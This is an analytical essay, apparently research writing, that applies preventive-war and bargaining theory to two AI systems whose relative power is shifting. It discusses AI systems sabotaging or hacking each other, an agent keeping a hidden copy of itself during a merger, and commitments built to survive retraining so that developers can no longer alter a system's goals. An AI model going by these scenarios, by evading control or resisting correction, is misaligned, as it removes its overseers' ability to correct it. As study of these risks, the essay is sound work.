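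*War and Power*, a set of lecture notes, presents a version of their model in which A grows stronger over a transition period and can challenge B at any time, and B can resist or give in. Fighting becomes less attractive to B as B weakens and has less time left to enjoy the result, so after a critical date B concedes whatever A could expect to win by force. A knows this and usually does better to wait for that date.

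Suppose that both sides are indifferent to risk, and that the share A could expect from a war rises from 40 to 60 percent over the transition. If a war would do each side damage worth 2.5 percent of everything at stake in the period, B would resist until the two were equally strong and give in afterward. At the start of the transition, A would prefer to fight only if it held less than 20 percent of the prize, half the share it could expect from a war. Regularly adjusting how the prize is divided prevents such a gap. In Kim and Morrow's own results, the predictable shift does not by itself give either side a reason for war, and the decision to fight depends on how each side judges the changing risks of fighting.

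However, the model allows a war only if both sides are willing to fight. In the example, if A starts with 40 percent of the prize, B would get 57.5 percent of the total value by fighting at the start and only 52.5 percent by waiting and conceding. B doesn't attack because it can't start a war alone in the model. An AI system could attack a rival's machines whether or not the rival wanted to fight. Steady adjustment removes A's reason to fight, but it causes B the same gradual loss that the declining side in Fearon's model goes to war to avoid.

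### Growth that an AI system does not choose

B can deter A from growing only if A controls its own growth. An AI system that ran its own research or bought its own computing capacity might fit the model well. But if a developer decides when to train the next version, A can't cancel the training run in response to B's threats. B would have to threaten the developer, which may be unable to stop because its competitors won't. Some growth requires no decision by A's side, as when chips become cheaper or another laboratory publishes a better method that suits A's hardware.

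Foresight can therefore mean either detecting that a rival has begun to invest or predicting growth that nobody will stop. Detection helps to keep the peace because the rival can expect to be punished for investing. Predicting growth that nobody will stop gives nobody a reason to hold back, and it leaves B with the choice from the previous section, to fight now or accept a worse deal later. A system could be excellent at predicting growth, for example by extrapolating from past progress, and still be unable to tell what its rival is doing now.

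When B cannot stop the growth, some uncertainty about it may even help prevent war. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, a rival of the United States needs less reassurance if it doubts that a decisive strategic advantage is possible or that the United States is about to get one. An accurate forecast could remove both doubts.

### Seeing the investment in time

Even if A does control its own growth, B has to notice an investment before it pays off. The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes the case for openness in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. She argues that the main danger on the way to very capable AI is a long period in which states cannot judge each other's progress, and that faster development could be safer if governments could follow it through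 published test results and the amount of computing power in use. But she notes that AI has no equivalent of a missile count, because much of the progress is hidden in datasets, private code and company computers.

Even if B knows that A is growing, it may not know what the growth is for. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so similar that an inspector could tell them apart only by looking at secrets no state wants to reveal. Debs and Monteiro's signal produces no false alarms, but B might see the same training run whether A meant to serve customers or to break into B's machines. Vaynman and Volpe also expect AI to cut the time needed to convert civilian systems to military use from months to hours, which would leave B little time to respond once A's purpose became clear.

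Peaceful uses also give A more reason to take the risk. In the two-round example, suppose the investment would also earn A 20 in the second round from ordinary business, unless B struck first. A successful investment would be worth 110 to A instead of 90, and B would have to detect 83 percent of investments instead of 75 percent to deter A.

The model assumes a delay between a visible investment and its payoff, but a new algorithm could make A much stronger on existing hardware with no visible investment and no delay. B would then have no interval in which to threaten a strike. A gain that nobody foresaw wouldn't cause a preventive war either, since B would already be the weaker side when it found out. The situation is worse if B can predict that A will probably find such an algorithm within a few months but could not observe the discovery, because B's only opportunity to strike would then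 come before there was anything to see.

### Whether A would believe the threat

In the model, A believes B's threat because striking is plainly in B's interest. The closest proposal for real AI development is about states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, describes a standoff in which each state refrains from a bid for AI dominance because its rivals would sabotage the project. Rivals could tamper with the training data through insiders, degrade the training run by hacking, or, as a last resort, fire missiles at data centers. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction and regard it as the default.

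*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* disputes this, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would also be too unreliable to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a point could be defined, for example as training a model with a certain level of hacking ability. But for the threat to work, security would also have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the models but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage each other's projects.

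AI systems might be able to attack each other more easily than states can, since one successful intrusion could be enough. But they might find it harder to threaten each other, because B would lose the use of an undisclosed flaw in A's software by revealing it. A threat will not stop A from investing if A doesn't know about it or doesn't believe it.

B is readier to strike when a war would do less damage, but mistakes also become more likely. In the row of the table where B detects half of all investments, reducing the damage of a war from 20 to 10 would raise the share of mistaken wars from 25 to 50 percent. The political scientist Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that an attacker with little to lose from an attack has little reason to hold back, even when the attack is unlikely to succeed. He adds that attackers who expect to remain hidden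 are hard to deter with threats of retaliation. If A could not be sure who had sabotaged it, it might also not learn that its growth had prompted the attack.

### What the peace costs

Under perfect visibility, peace leaves A weak. In the two-round example, A gets 60 instead of the 90 it would get by growing unopposed, and B gets 140 instead of 100. Together they are slightly better off, because the investment would have cost 10 and only moved part of the prize from B to A. But if growth is useful in itself, deterrence can leave them worse off. With the extra 20 from ordinary business, the pair would get 210 if A grew unopposed, but they get 200 under deterrence. An AI system that could cure diseases or design better power plants might forgo much more than that because a rival feared the same abilities. If both sides threaten each other, both slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts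 this in favor of deterrence because it considers a race dangerous, though it does not expect the slowdown to become a permanent halt.

A might want something in return for staying weak. Debs and Monteiro give the conditions under which B could pay A not to invest. In the longer example, where a strike set A back by three rounds, an extra 3 units a round would satisfy A and still suit B better than risking war. If a strike set A back by twenty rounds, no payment would work, because A would need at least 2.6 units a round and B would pay no more than 2 when one strike could keep A weak for so long. A negotiated limit on growth could share the burden more evenly, but only if A and B could bind themselves to it.

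If A is not paid, it has a continuing reason to hide its investments and protect its machines from attack. Better protection would weaken the threat that keeps A from growing. For states, *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, and that this would be dangerously unstable.

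## The argument that AI systems could bind themselves to keep the peace

A limit on A's growth, or a promise to treat B well afterward, keeps the peace only if A cannot later go back on it. States have few ways to give such assurances because their leaders change, outsiders cannot read those leaders' minds, and no court can hold a great power to its word. AI systems might do better because they are programs. A rival could read a system's code, run a copy of it and perhaps prove what it will do. If A could bind its own future behavior, the commitment problem would disappear, and B would have no reason to attack even if it foresaw A's rise.

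### What a binding promise is worth

In the earlier example, two AI agents share 100 units of computing capacity a month. A war would destroy 20 units, and an upgrade will raise A's chance of winning from 40 to 80 percent. B attacks because it expects 4,800 units from war and at most 3,664 from peace. A then expects 3,200.

Now suppose A can make a promise it cannot break. A permanent split of 58 units for B and 42 for A is worth 5,800 to B and 4,200 to A, so each gains 1,000 compared with war. Any permanent split that gives B between 48 and 68 units would leave both at least as well off as war would. The upgrade still goes ahead, and A would still win a later war 80 percent of the time, but the forecast no longer gives B a reason to fight. A benefits from being bound, even though next month it will hold 42 units when it could have fought for 64.

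The promise has to be conditional. If A bound itself never to fight, B could take all 100 units. A must instead bind itself to leave B its 58 units as long as B leaves A its 42.

A weaker promise can also be enough, because it only has to close the gap of 1,136 between B's payoffs from peace and war. Suppose a third party holds 15 of the 100 units and lets both agents use them, but will destroy them if A attacks. After the upgrade, A could expect only 52 units a month from fighting (80 percent of 65), so it could credibly leave B 48. If B also gets all 100 units this month, peace is worth up to 4,852 to it, slightly more than war.

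### Reading the other side's program

The simplest way for B to check A's promise is to test a copy of A. B runs the copy in a simulated world where the upgrade has succeeded and checks whether the copy still leaves B its 58 units. Good behavior in many such tests is evidence that the real A would keep its promise, but not proof. The copy might recognize the simulation, and B can only test the situations it thinks of.

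Source code makes a stronger commitment possible. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before acting. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. For example, peace might give each side 3, mutual attack might give each 1, and a lone attacker might get 4 while its victim gets 0. Ordinary rational players both attack. But suppose each player submits a program that keeps the peace if the other's code is identical to its own and attacks otherwise. Each player then gets 3. A player who submits any other program will be attacked and get at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

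*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls these early constructions brittle because they rely on exact matches. Two peaceful agents could go to war because their programs were spaced differently. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a sturdier program. It cooperates only if it can find a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it, so no opponent can exploit it.

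Two of these programs cooperate with each other if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. If there is a short enough proof that both programs cooperate, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement "both programs cooperate" true. The code alone is enough to prove this implication. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A proof of cooperation therefore exists, and both programs find it.

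Programs can also simulate each other, but the simulations could nest forever. To prevent this, Caspar Oesterheld proposes that each program cooperate with a small probability without running a simulation, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its action. With a 5 percent chance of stopping at each level, the chain ends after 20 levels on average.

Programs may not need full access to each other's code to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues also gave programs only partial information about their opponents, and in their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments cooperation increased as the programs received more of it. Language models can write programs for such games, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that populations of these models reach approximate program equilibria.

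### Conditional commitments in general

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask whether advanced AI systems would find ways to avoid costly conflict. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) They say some agents might want conflict, out of spite or a taste for risk. Agents that would all prefer to avoid it might still fight because they have private information, cannot commit, or miscoordinate, as when both sides bind themselves to incompatible demands. Agents that are good enough at making commitments and disclosing information can solve the first two problems, but those abilities alone do not prevent miscoordination or remove a desire for conflict.

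The case for optimism about commitment draws on a 2010 result by Ehud Kalai and colleagues. Each agent has a device that commits it to cooperate if and only if the other agent's device would cooperate in return. If the agents have no private information, such devices always make possible an equilibrium in which nothing is wasted. A and B meet this condition when both foresee the upgrade and know each other's strength, so they could lock in the 58–42 split before the upgrade arrives.

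The theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that the agents will reach it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, two programs that always attack are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by changing alone. Kalai's result also allows any split that gives B between 48 and 68 units, and A and B may disagree about which is fair.

Di Giovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, extend the approach to agents with private information. An agent's device reveals that information only if the other's device would do the same and would then cooperate. An efficient equilibrium again exists. Conditional disclosure would help if A knew more than B about how strong the upgrade would make A.

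Preventive war adds a difficulty absent from a single round of program-reading. The program that matters to B is the one A will run after the upgrade, so A must bind itself not to replace its current code with a version that lacks the commitment.

### Merging into a joint successor

A and B could avoid that difficulty by ceasing to be separate agents. Writers on AI call this a value handshake. The agents examine each other's goals and agree on how much weight to give each set. They design a successor that pursues the agreed mix, and each checks the design. They then hand over their hardware to the successor and shut themselves down. Next month's upgrade makes the successor stronger, and A no longer exists to use it against B.

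The agents would have to specify the mix carefully, because the weight given to a side's goals can differ from the share of computing units those goals receive. If the successor measured each side's benefit by the logarithm of its computing units, so that each extra unit counted for less, weights of 58 and 42 percent would produce a 58–42 split. If it added up the weighted units instead, it would give all 100 units to B's goals, because they have the larger weight.

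Merging could be worth more than a fixed split. If A's projects needed fast processors and B's needed storage, the successor could give each what it needed most. Merging would also free the resources the two agents had been using to guard against each other.

The handover is the dangerous part, because if B gives up its hardware first and A has kept a hidden copy of itself, A can defeat both B and the successor. The agents could transfer their hardware in small steps, but each step shifts power, and under Powell's condition each shift would have to be small compared with the damage a war would do. Each agent would also have to be sure that the other had held nothing back.

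An agent might instead change what it wants. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an advanced AI system could have reason to change its own goals to become better at promising and bargaining. (The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal.) If A came to want B to have 58 units, it would not be tempted to break the deal. But other agents would need to be able to observe at least part of A's goals, and Miller and colleagues note that the same ability would help an agent make threats and blackmail others.

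### Why the ability to commit might come too late

Clifton and colleagues give three reasons why AI systems might still fail to use such devices. One is that adopting a technology for cooperation may itself be risky early on, when several systems are developing in competition. If A makes its code readable before B does, A may fall behind or give B a way to attack it.

The systems may also become able to attack each other before developers build what binding promises require, which is code that others can analyze and hardware that they can trust.

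The last reason is that it may be computationally infeasible to prove what a large neural network will do in every situation, whereas the programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are only a few lines long. More computing power helps the inspector, but it also lets the other side run a larger and more complicated system.

These obstacles matter most when power is shifting quickly. If A and B will have reliable commitment devices in a year but the upgrade arrives next month, B gains nothing from waiting for them. A slow or distant shift would give the agents time to develop the devices before B had to decide whether to attack.

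Clifton and colleagues also warn that partial gains in the ability to commit can make conflict worse. Suppose A and B learn to make binding threats before they learn to make those threats conditional on each other's commitments. War would now give A the equivalent of 32 units a month and B the equivalent of 48. A binds itself to fight unless it gets 45 units, which would leave B 55, more than B could expect from war. At the same moment, B binds itself to fight unless it gets 60, which would leave A 40. Either demand alone would have succeeded, but together they require 105 units when only 100 are available, so the agents fight. Each agent also has a reason to commit first, which leaves little time to find out what the other wants.

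### Giving up power instead of promising not to use it

A may not need to bind its behavior if it can give away some of its future strength. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) asks why rising states would not do this whenever their growth threatened to cause war. In its basic model, two sides with complete information divide a territory that both want and a stock of resources, such as weapons, that matter only for winning a war. The division of resources in one round sets each side's chance of winning in the next, so the rising side can hand over enough resources to limit what it can demand later. Chadefaux proves that no shift in power leads to war in this model, however large or rapid it would otherwise have been.

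In the two-agent example, A would have to hold its chance of winning at 65 percent instead of letting it rise to 80. It might do this by running the upgrade on fewer machines or giving B a copy. A could then get only 52 units a month by fighting, the same as when a third party held 15 units. A would still get at least 5,148 units from peace, compared with 3,200 from the war that B would otherwise start.

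States have made such concessions. The growth of the American fleet worried Britain, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 checked it. The treaty led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the eighteenth century, the minister Choiseul kept the French navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Chadefaux thinks such restraint is more common than the record suggests, because states often limit their growth without formal negotiation.

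Computing hardware looks well suited to this kind of bargain, since agents can count it, divide it and transfer control of it. But Chadefaux gives several reasons why bargaining over power can fail, and most could apply to AI systems.

Some sources of strength, such as knowledge, training and experience, are hard to give up. Chadefaux considers this a minor problem for states, because knowledge wins few wars without material forces. It could be more serious for AI systems. A might delete a method for breaking into B's machines, but B could not easily confirm that A had kept no copy, and A might need very little hardware to use one.

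Other sources of power, such as a state's first nuclear weapon, cannot be divided, so a concession may be either too small to reassure the declining side or so large that the rising side then has to fear its rival.

Giving up hardware to satisfy B also weakens A against third parties such as C. If A has many rivals, appeasing one of them could leave it worse off than fighting that rival would.

Domestic politics can also block or undo an agreement. Many in Japan's army and on its political right saw the London Naval Agreement of 1930 as a betrayal, and someone tried to assassinate the prime minister who had signed it. A later leader may abandon the deal. The nearest equivalents for an AI system are a developer that refuses to give away hardware it owns, or one that retrains the system after the system has made an agreement.

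Finally, a limit on power may be unacceptable because it also restricts peaceful activity. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to curb military competition without losing the civilian benefits of the same technology. A cap on computing capacity that kept A's chance of winning at 65 percent would also restrict A's research and ordinary business.

### When a concession strengthens the rival

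*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models bargaining over something that, like computing capacity, is both the prize and a source of power. Two states divide territory in each period, and the territory each holds in one period determines its chance of winning a war in the next. Any concession could lead to further demands, which might give the weaker state a reason to fight at once.

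Fearon found that the states would not go to war, provided that the chance of winning changes smoothly with the territory held. The stronger state can always find a demand so small that the other prefers giving in to fighting. If each state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, the state making the demands can take an extra *c*(1 − δ)² of the territory each period, where *c* is the other's cost of war as a fraction of the whole territory's value for one period and δ is the discount factor. If war would cost the other state half a year's value and the discount factor is 0.9, it can take half a percent of the territory a year. Starting from an even split, it would take about a century to absorb its rival.

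The bargaining is peaceful, but one side may slowly disappear. If small gains in territory barely change the odds of winning, the states tend toward a stable and roughly equal division, but if they change the odds a lot, the side that starts ahead takes nearly everything. A declining AI agent could therefore be gradually eliminated even if neither side ever attacks.

War becomes possible if a small concession would sharply raise the other side's odds of winning a later war. In one of Fearon's examples, a river separates two states, and a state that gains a foothold on the far bank can easily conquer the rest of its rival's land. The rival may fight rather than give up any land there, even if it would have accepted a slightly worse border had no further losses followed.

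For AI systems, the river might be the amount of hardware A needs to search B's software for flaws quickly enough to break in. Suppose A and B share 100 units a year, A holds 40 of them, and each would win a war half the time. If each side would lose 50 units once by fighting, and the discount factor is 0.9, war is worth 450 to either side. A's present share is worth only 400, so A will fight unless it gets more. But one more unit would take A across the threshold and raise its chance of winning to 90 percent. If B gave up that unit, it would keep 59 units this year but could count on only about 45, in today's value, from all later years combined, so B would rather fight now. A permanent split of 47 units for A and 53 for B would be better for both than war, but it requires a promise that A will not use its new advantage.

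Chadefaux found another exception by dropping Fearon's assumption that both sides are equally patient. If the rising side cares less about the future than the declining side does, it may refuse to give up enough now to make a later peace acceptable, and a steep enough shift in power then leads to war. An AI system that expected its developer to replace it within a year might care less about the future than a rival that planned for decades.

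### Knowing which code is running

A could show B a peaceful program and run a different one. A technique called remote attestation addresses this. When a machine loads a program, a protected part of its chip computes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a secret key. B checks the signature and compares the signed fingerprint with one it computes from the code A showed it. B must still trust the chip's manufacturer and be confident that nobody has tampered with the chip.

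*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) uses attestation in a system for binding AI agents that act for people or companies. The parties write their contract in a formal language. The agent runs inside a sealed environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through an agreed set of tools. Each time the agent uses a tool, it must supply a proof that the action complies with the contract, and a small checking program blocks the action if it rejects the proof. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold even if the agent is hostile.

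For A and B, the contract could forbid A from using more than 42 units or touching B's machines. B would not have to predict what A will want after the upgrade, so no one would need to prove how a large neural network will behave. But B would have to trust the checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does in the world. So far the design covers one agent under one contract, and its worked example is a family's travel booking. The design also would not restrict a copy of A running somewhere else.

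*Demonstrating Restraint* identifies the same gap in its discussion of states. A rival needs to know that the AI systems it can see are unable or unwilling to attack it, and that no hidden systems exist. Ruling those out might require tracking large amounts of computing hardware throughout a country, to make sure no secret data center could train one.

### Inspection as a source of danger

Inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also help the inspector attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. In their model, a deal must let the monitoring side detect violations reliably enough to deter them, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If deterring violations requires more openness than that limit allows, no agreement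 is possible.

In the earlier example of an investment that B may or may not detect, B got 140 from peace and 120 from striking when visibility was perfect. If the access B needed for inspections also raised the value of a strike by more than 20, B would do better to attack an innocent A than to keep to the agreed terms. A would foresee this and refuse the inspections.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms competitions that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow its government. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, but the great powers did limit battleships, which they could count through ordinary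 espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without entering the other's territory.

AI systems look like a hard case by this standard. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, which are large and easy to tell apart from civilian vessels. B must read A's code to confirm A's good intentions, but that code might contain a flaw that lets B break in.

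A sealed checker could ease the trade-off. In Ciliberto and colleagues' travel example, the family sees a log of the agent's actions but never its reasoning. B might similarly learn that A was keeping its promise without learning how A's defenses worked. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two sides always reach a deal if monitoring gives B no military advantage, however great the temptation to cheat. A search for hidden copies would be harder to carry out without exposing A's other secrets, because B would have to look where A keeps them.

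### When the rival is sure of the shift

In the simplest model in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a country that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage may be restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The country first sends a signal, such as a public promise that it would be penalized for breaking. The rival then decides whether to attack. If it doesn't, the country gains its advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. The promise reassures the rival only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as what an aggressive country would gain.

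A country cannot prove that it is peaceful by making a sacrifice in advance, because an aggressive country would make the same sacrifice. The aggressive country has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack. Penalties that look severe today may also become trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and more powerful. Its intentions might change once it has that much power, and its past restraint among equals is weak evidence of how it would behave once it has no equals.

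In the two-agent example, B needs a binding promise from A to hold back only if B is more than about 64 percent sure that the upgrade will work. If B thinks the chance is even, it could hope for 36 units a month from next month on if the upgrade works and 68 if it doesn't, or 52 on average. If B also gets all 100 units this month, peace could be worth about 5,250 to it, more than the 4,800 it expects from war, so A may not need to promise anything. A forecast that raised B's confidence from 50 to 95 percent would create a commitment problem, even if A's plans had not changed.

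*Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that a country could keep many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the country broke its word. This resembles the arrangement in which a third party held 15 of A's units. If the upgrade made A certain to win, the third party would have to hold about 28 units instead. If A were that strong, it might also try to recapture the hardware, but it would have to do so at the same moment it attacked B.

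The promise may not have to last forever, since a rival that expects to catch up in a few years needs protection only until then. For a longer commitment, each AI system would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers this technically very difficult, and risky because people may need to change an AI system's goals if those goals turn out to be harmful. A commitment that survived every attempt to retrain the system would reassure its rivals because its developers could no longer make such changes.

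## Whether better forecasts bring more wars or fewer

A confident forecast of A's upgrade can give B a reason to attack, but a better forecast may also show B that no upgrade is coming. Whether better forecasts lead to more wars or fewer depends on what B would have believed without them. Holding A's actual growth fixed and improving only the prediction helps isolate the effect of accuracy.

### The same shifts with better information

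In this invented example, A and B again share 100 units of computing capacity a month, and a war would permanently destroy 20 of them. A would have a 40 percent chance of winning a war today. Both agents are very patient and indifferent to risk, nobody can stop A's growth, and B makes the offers. Under Powell's condition, B fights if it expects A's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points on average.

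Suppose there is a one-in-four probability that A's chance will jump by 40 points next month, and that otherwise it will stay the same. The average shift is 10 points, so agents who know only these odds never fight. Agents with perfect forecasts fight whenever the jump is coming, which is a quarter of the time. If the probability of the jump is instead three quarters, the average shift is 30 points. Agents who know only the odds then always fight, while agents with perfect forecasts fight three quarters of the time.

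Accuracy thus matches wars to real shifts, and the agents' prior expectation decides whether the total rises or falls. When jumps are rare, perfect forecasts cause wars that ignorance would have prevented, which is the danger *Demonstrating Restraint* sees in a rival that is sure of the shift. When jumps are common, perfect forecasts prevent wars over growth that never comes. The dividing line is a probability of 62.5 percent, where the average shift is exactly 25 points. (The similar figure of 64 percent in the previous section was for slightly less patient agents.)

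B gains from the better forecast in both cases, but A may not. With a one-quarter chance of a jump and no forecast, the agents stay at peace, and on average B gets 60 units a month and A gets 40. With perfect forecasts, B gets 63 and A gets 32, and war destroys the other 5. B would want the forecast even though it reduces their combined total, and A would prefer that nobody could predict its growth.

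The effect of better forecasts also depends on how much a war destroys. If a war destroyed only 5 units, agents who knew only the odds would fight over a 14 percent chance of the jump, so perfect forecasts would prevent many needless wars. If it destroyed 28 units, these agents would fight only if they were more than 97 percent sure of the jump. They would almost always stay at peace, so perfect forecasts would mostly add wars.

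Most real forecasts are useful but imperfect. Suppose B's forecasting method is equally accurate whether or not the jump is coming, and B knows how accurate it is.

| How often the forecast is correct | Chance of war if the jump has a probability of one quarter | Chance of war if the jump has a probability of three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent (a coin toss) | 0 | 100 percent |
| 70 percent | 0 | 60 percent |
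| 80 percent | 0 | 65 percent |
| 90 percent | 30 percent | 70 percent |
| 100 percent | 25 percent | 75 percent |

When jumps are rare, many alarms are false. At 80 percent accuracy, an alarm means only a 57 percent chance of a jump, so B ignores it. At 90 percent, the chance rises to 75 percent, so B attacks, and a quarter of those attacks are mistaken. Further improvement makes war somewhat less frequent by removing these mistakes.

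When jumps are common, even a mediocre forecast that no jump is coming can be enough for B to hold back from attacking. Some of these forecasts are wrong, so B sometimes leaves A alone just before A overtakes it. Further improvement removes these errors, and war becomes more frequent again. Improving forecasts could therefore raise the risk of war at one stage and lower it at another.

People often expect better-informed rivals to fight less, largely because of models in which power does not shift and fully informed parties always reach a deal. Powell thinks these models leave out adversaries who would fight even if they knew everything about each other. War between such adversaries becomes more likely as they learn more.

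### Caution and waiting

These calculations assume that the agents don't mind gambling. If each agent instead valued four times as many units only twice as much, a 60 percent chance of winning 80 units a month would be worth no more to B than a guaranteed 29. After the jump, A would accept 51 units rather than fight. That would leave B 49, so B would not attack even if it knew that the jump was coming. B would attack only if it expected A's chance of winning to rise by more than about 54 points, instead of 25.

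A cautious agent dislikes risk, and peace with a rival whose growth is uncertain is risky too. In this example, war is riskier because the loser gets nothing.

*Unfair Fights*, by the political scientist Robert Schub, adds caution to Fearon's model as an extra cost of war. This cost is highest when the odds are even. A declining side that is almost certain to win has little reason for caution, so a smaller expected shift in power is enough to make it attack.

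In *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Schub argue that states are on average more prudent when they are less certain how a war would end. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) attributes this caution to the possibility that other states might join either side. When power is very uneven, the stronger state can dismiss that possibility and count on victory. Two AI systems that could reliably simulate a conflict between them might lose this source of restraint, even if they could not predict each other's growth.

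Uncertainty can also make waiting worthwhile. In the example where the jump has a probability of three quarters, B expects 48 units a month from attacking at once. If it could learn in advance whether the jump was coming, and attack only if necessary, it would expect 53. B would therefore postpone the attack, and a quarter of the time it would find that it had no reason to fight. Waiting is less attractive if the jump might come before B finds out.

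### Forecasts that only one side has

If B alone foresees the jump, its forecast creates the same problem as private information about present strength. A has reason to doubt B's warnings, because B could get better terms by exaggerating the danger.

If only A knows whether it will grow, B has to act on the probability that it will, much as it does when A can hide an investment. But once A has a way to prove that it won't grow, B will treat a failure to offer that proof as evidence of growth.

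Haonan Dong (2023), in *The Politics of Delay in Crisis Negotiation*, models a rising state that tries to hide its growth by stalling. Its rival sees the talks drag on but doesn't know whether the other state is about to become stronger or is only held up by illness, bad communications or domestic politics. The rival would attack if it knew that the delay was hiding a large shift. If it thinks the other state is unlikely to be rising, it waits, and the shift may take place peacefully.

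This protection weakens with each delay. Suppose that a quarter of possible rivals are rising, that a rising rival always stalls, and that any other rival has an accidental delay half the time. B should then put the chance that A is rising at 40 percent after one delay, 57 percent after two, and 73 percent after three, which is above the 62.5 percent at which B attacks in the earlier example.

Dong interprets the talks before the Russo-Japanese War this way. Russian diplomats blamed bureaucracy, illness in the royal family and the emperor's holidays for their slow replies. Japan tolerated the delays for months, then decided that Russia was using the time to strengthen its forces, and went to war. In 1915 the Chinese foreign minister, Lu Tseng-Tsiang, drew out talks over Japan's Twenty-One Demands by pleading poor health and the need to consult his president, while Chinese diplomats secretly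 sought support from other powers. Japan did not suspect this, kept negotiating, and finally had to reduce its demands.

Better forecasting by B would defeat such tactics, because A could no longer pass off a deliberate delay as an accident. It would also make an honest A safer when a real accident caused a delay.

### Overconfidence

An agent that trusts a poor forecast too much can be more dangerous than one with no forecast. Suppose again that the jump has a 25 percent chance of happening, and that B's method is correct 70 percent of the time. B should ignore the alarms. But if B believes the method is correct 95 percent of the time, it will think an alarm means an 86 percent chance of the jump, when the true chance is 44 percent. It will attack 40 percent of the time, and more than half of those wars will be mistaken. With no forecast B would never attack, and with a perfect one it would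 attack 25 percent of the time.

A developer could reduce this danger by training B to judge correctly how often its forecasts are wrong, even if the forecasts became no more accurate. But that would help only if B acted on its stated confidence.

Blainey blamed wars on disagreements about present strength, and *Robert Schub*, in Chicago Policy Review, also links such disagreements to a higher risk of war. Overconfidence about one's own growth has a different effect. If A and B each expect to be stronger relative to the other next year, each has a reason to put off a fight. More accurate forecasts would show one of them that it would be relatively weaker by then.

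### Looking further ahead

The previous examples of long-range forecasts involved a lasting decline. If A and B could both foresee that A's lead would be temporary, B might be calmer, but at its peak A would become the agent that expects to decline.

Suppose that A's chance of winning will rise from 40 to 80 percent next month and fall back to 40 a month later, and that both agents have a monthly discount factor of 0.99. At its peak, A could expect 6,400 units in present value from a war. The most that B could credibly offer A at that point is about 5,250, because B would later be strong enough to take the rest, so A would attack. B can foresee this today, so it expects at most 1,684 from peace, compared with 4,800 from attacking first. If A's lead were permanent, B could hope for 3,664 from peace, so foreseeing its own recovery makes B's position worse.

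This fits Levy's view that the preventive motive is stronger when a later war seems more likely. If A and B expected to keep overtaking each other, each could have a reason to strike whenever it was ahead. They would need a way to divide the gains over the whole cycle, but a promise made by the agent that was behind would be hard to enforce once it recovered.

With a longer forecast, B also learns of the expected shift while A is still weak. Schub argues that fighting a weak rival usually brings smaller losses, so a smaller expected shift is enough to make a strike worthwhile. Early warning would leave more time for an agreement, but B would also learn of the danger when its losses from attacking would be smallest.

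### Forecasts that cause conflict

A forecast can also help bring about the event it predicts. A laboratory game in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) shows how this could happen. Two benign players each get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both compete. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the other gets 1. Neither wants to exploit the other, but cooperating makes sense only if there is at least an even chance that the other will cooperate too.

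If both players trust a forecast of conflict, both will compete and the forecast will come true. A forecast of cooperation would also have come true if both had trusted it. A forecaster with a good record may therefore have caused the conflicts it predicted.

In the experiment, players did not know whether their partner was benign or would rather exploit them. Before the main round, they played one for lower stakes, where cooperation could serve as evidence of benign aims. In theory, benign players can always reassure each other if the first round's stakes are right, however little they trust each other at the start. Yoder and Haynes found that early cooperation helped, but less than the theory predicted, and that low initial trust made cooperation much harder even between benign players. A gloomy forecast could also make cooperation harder by lowering trust before the parties had dealt with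 each other.

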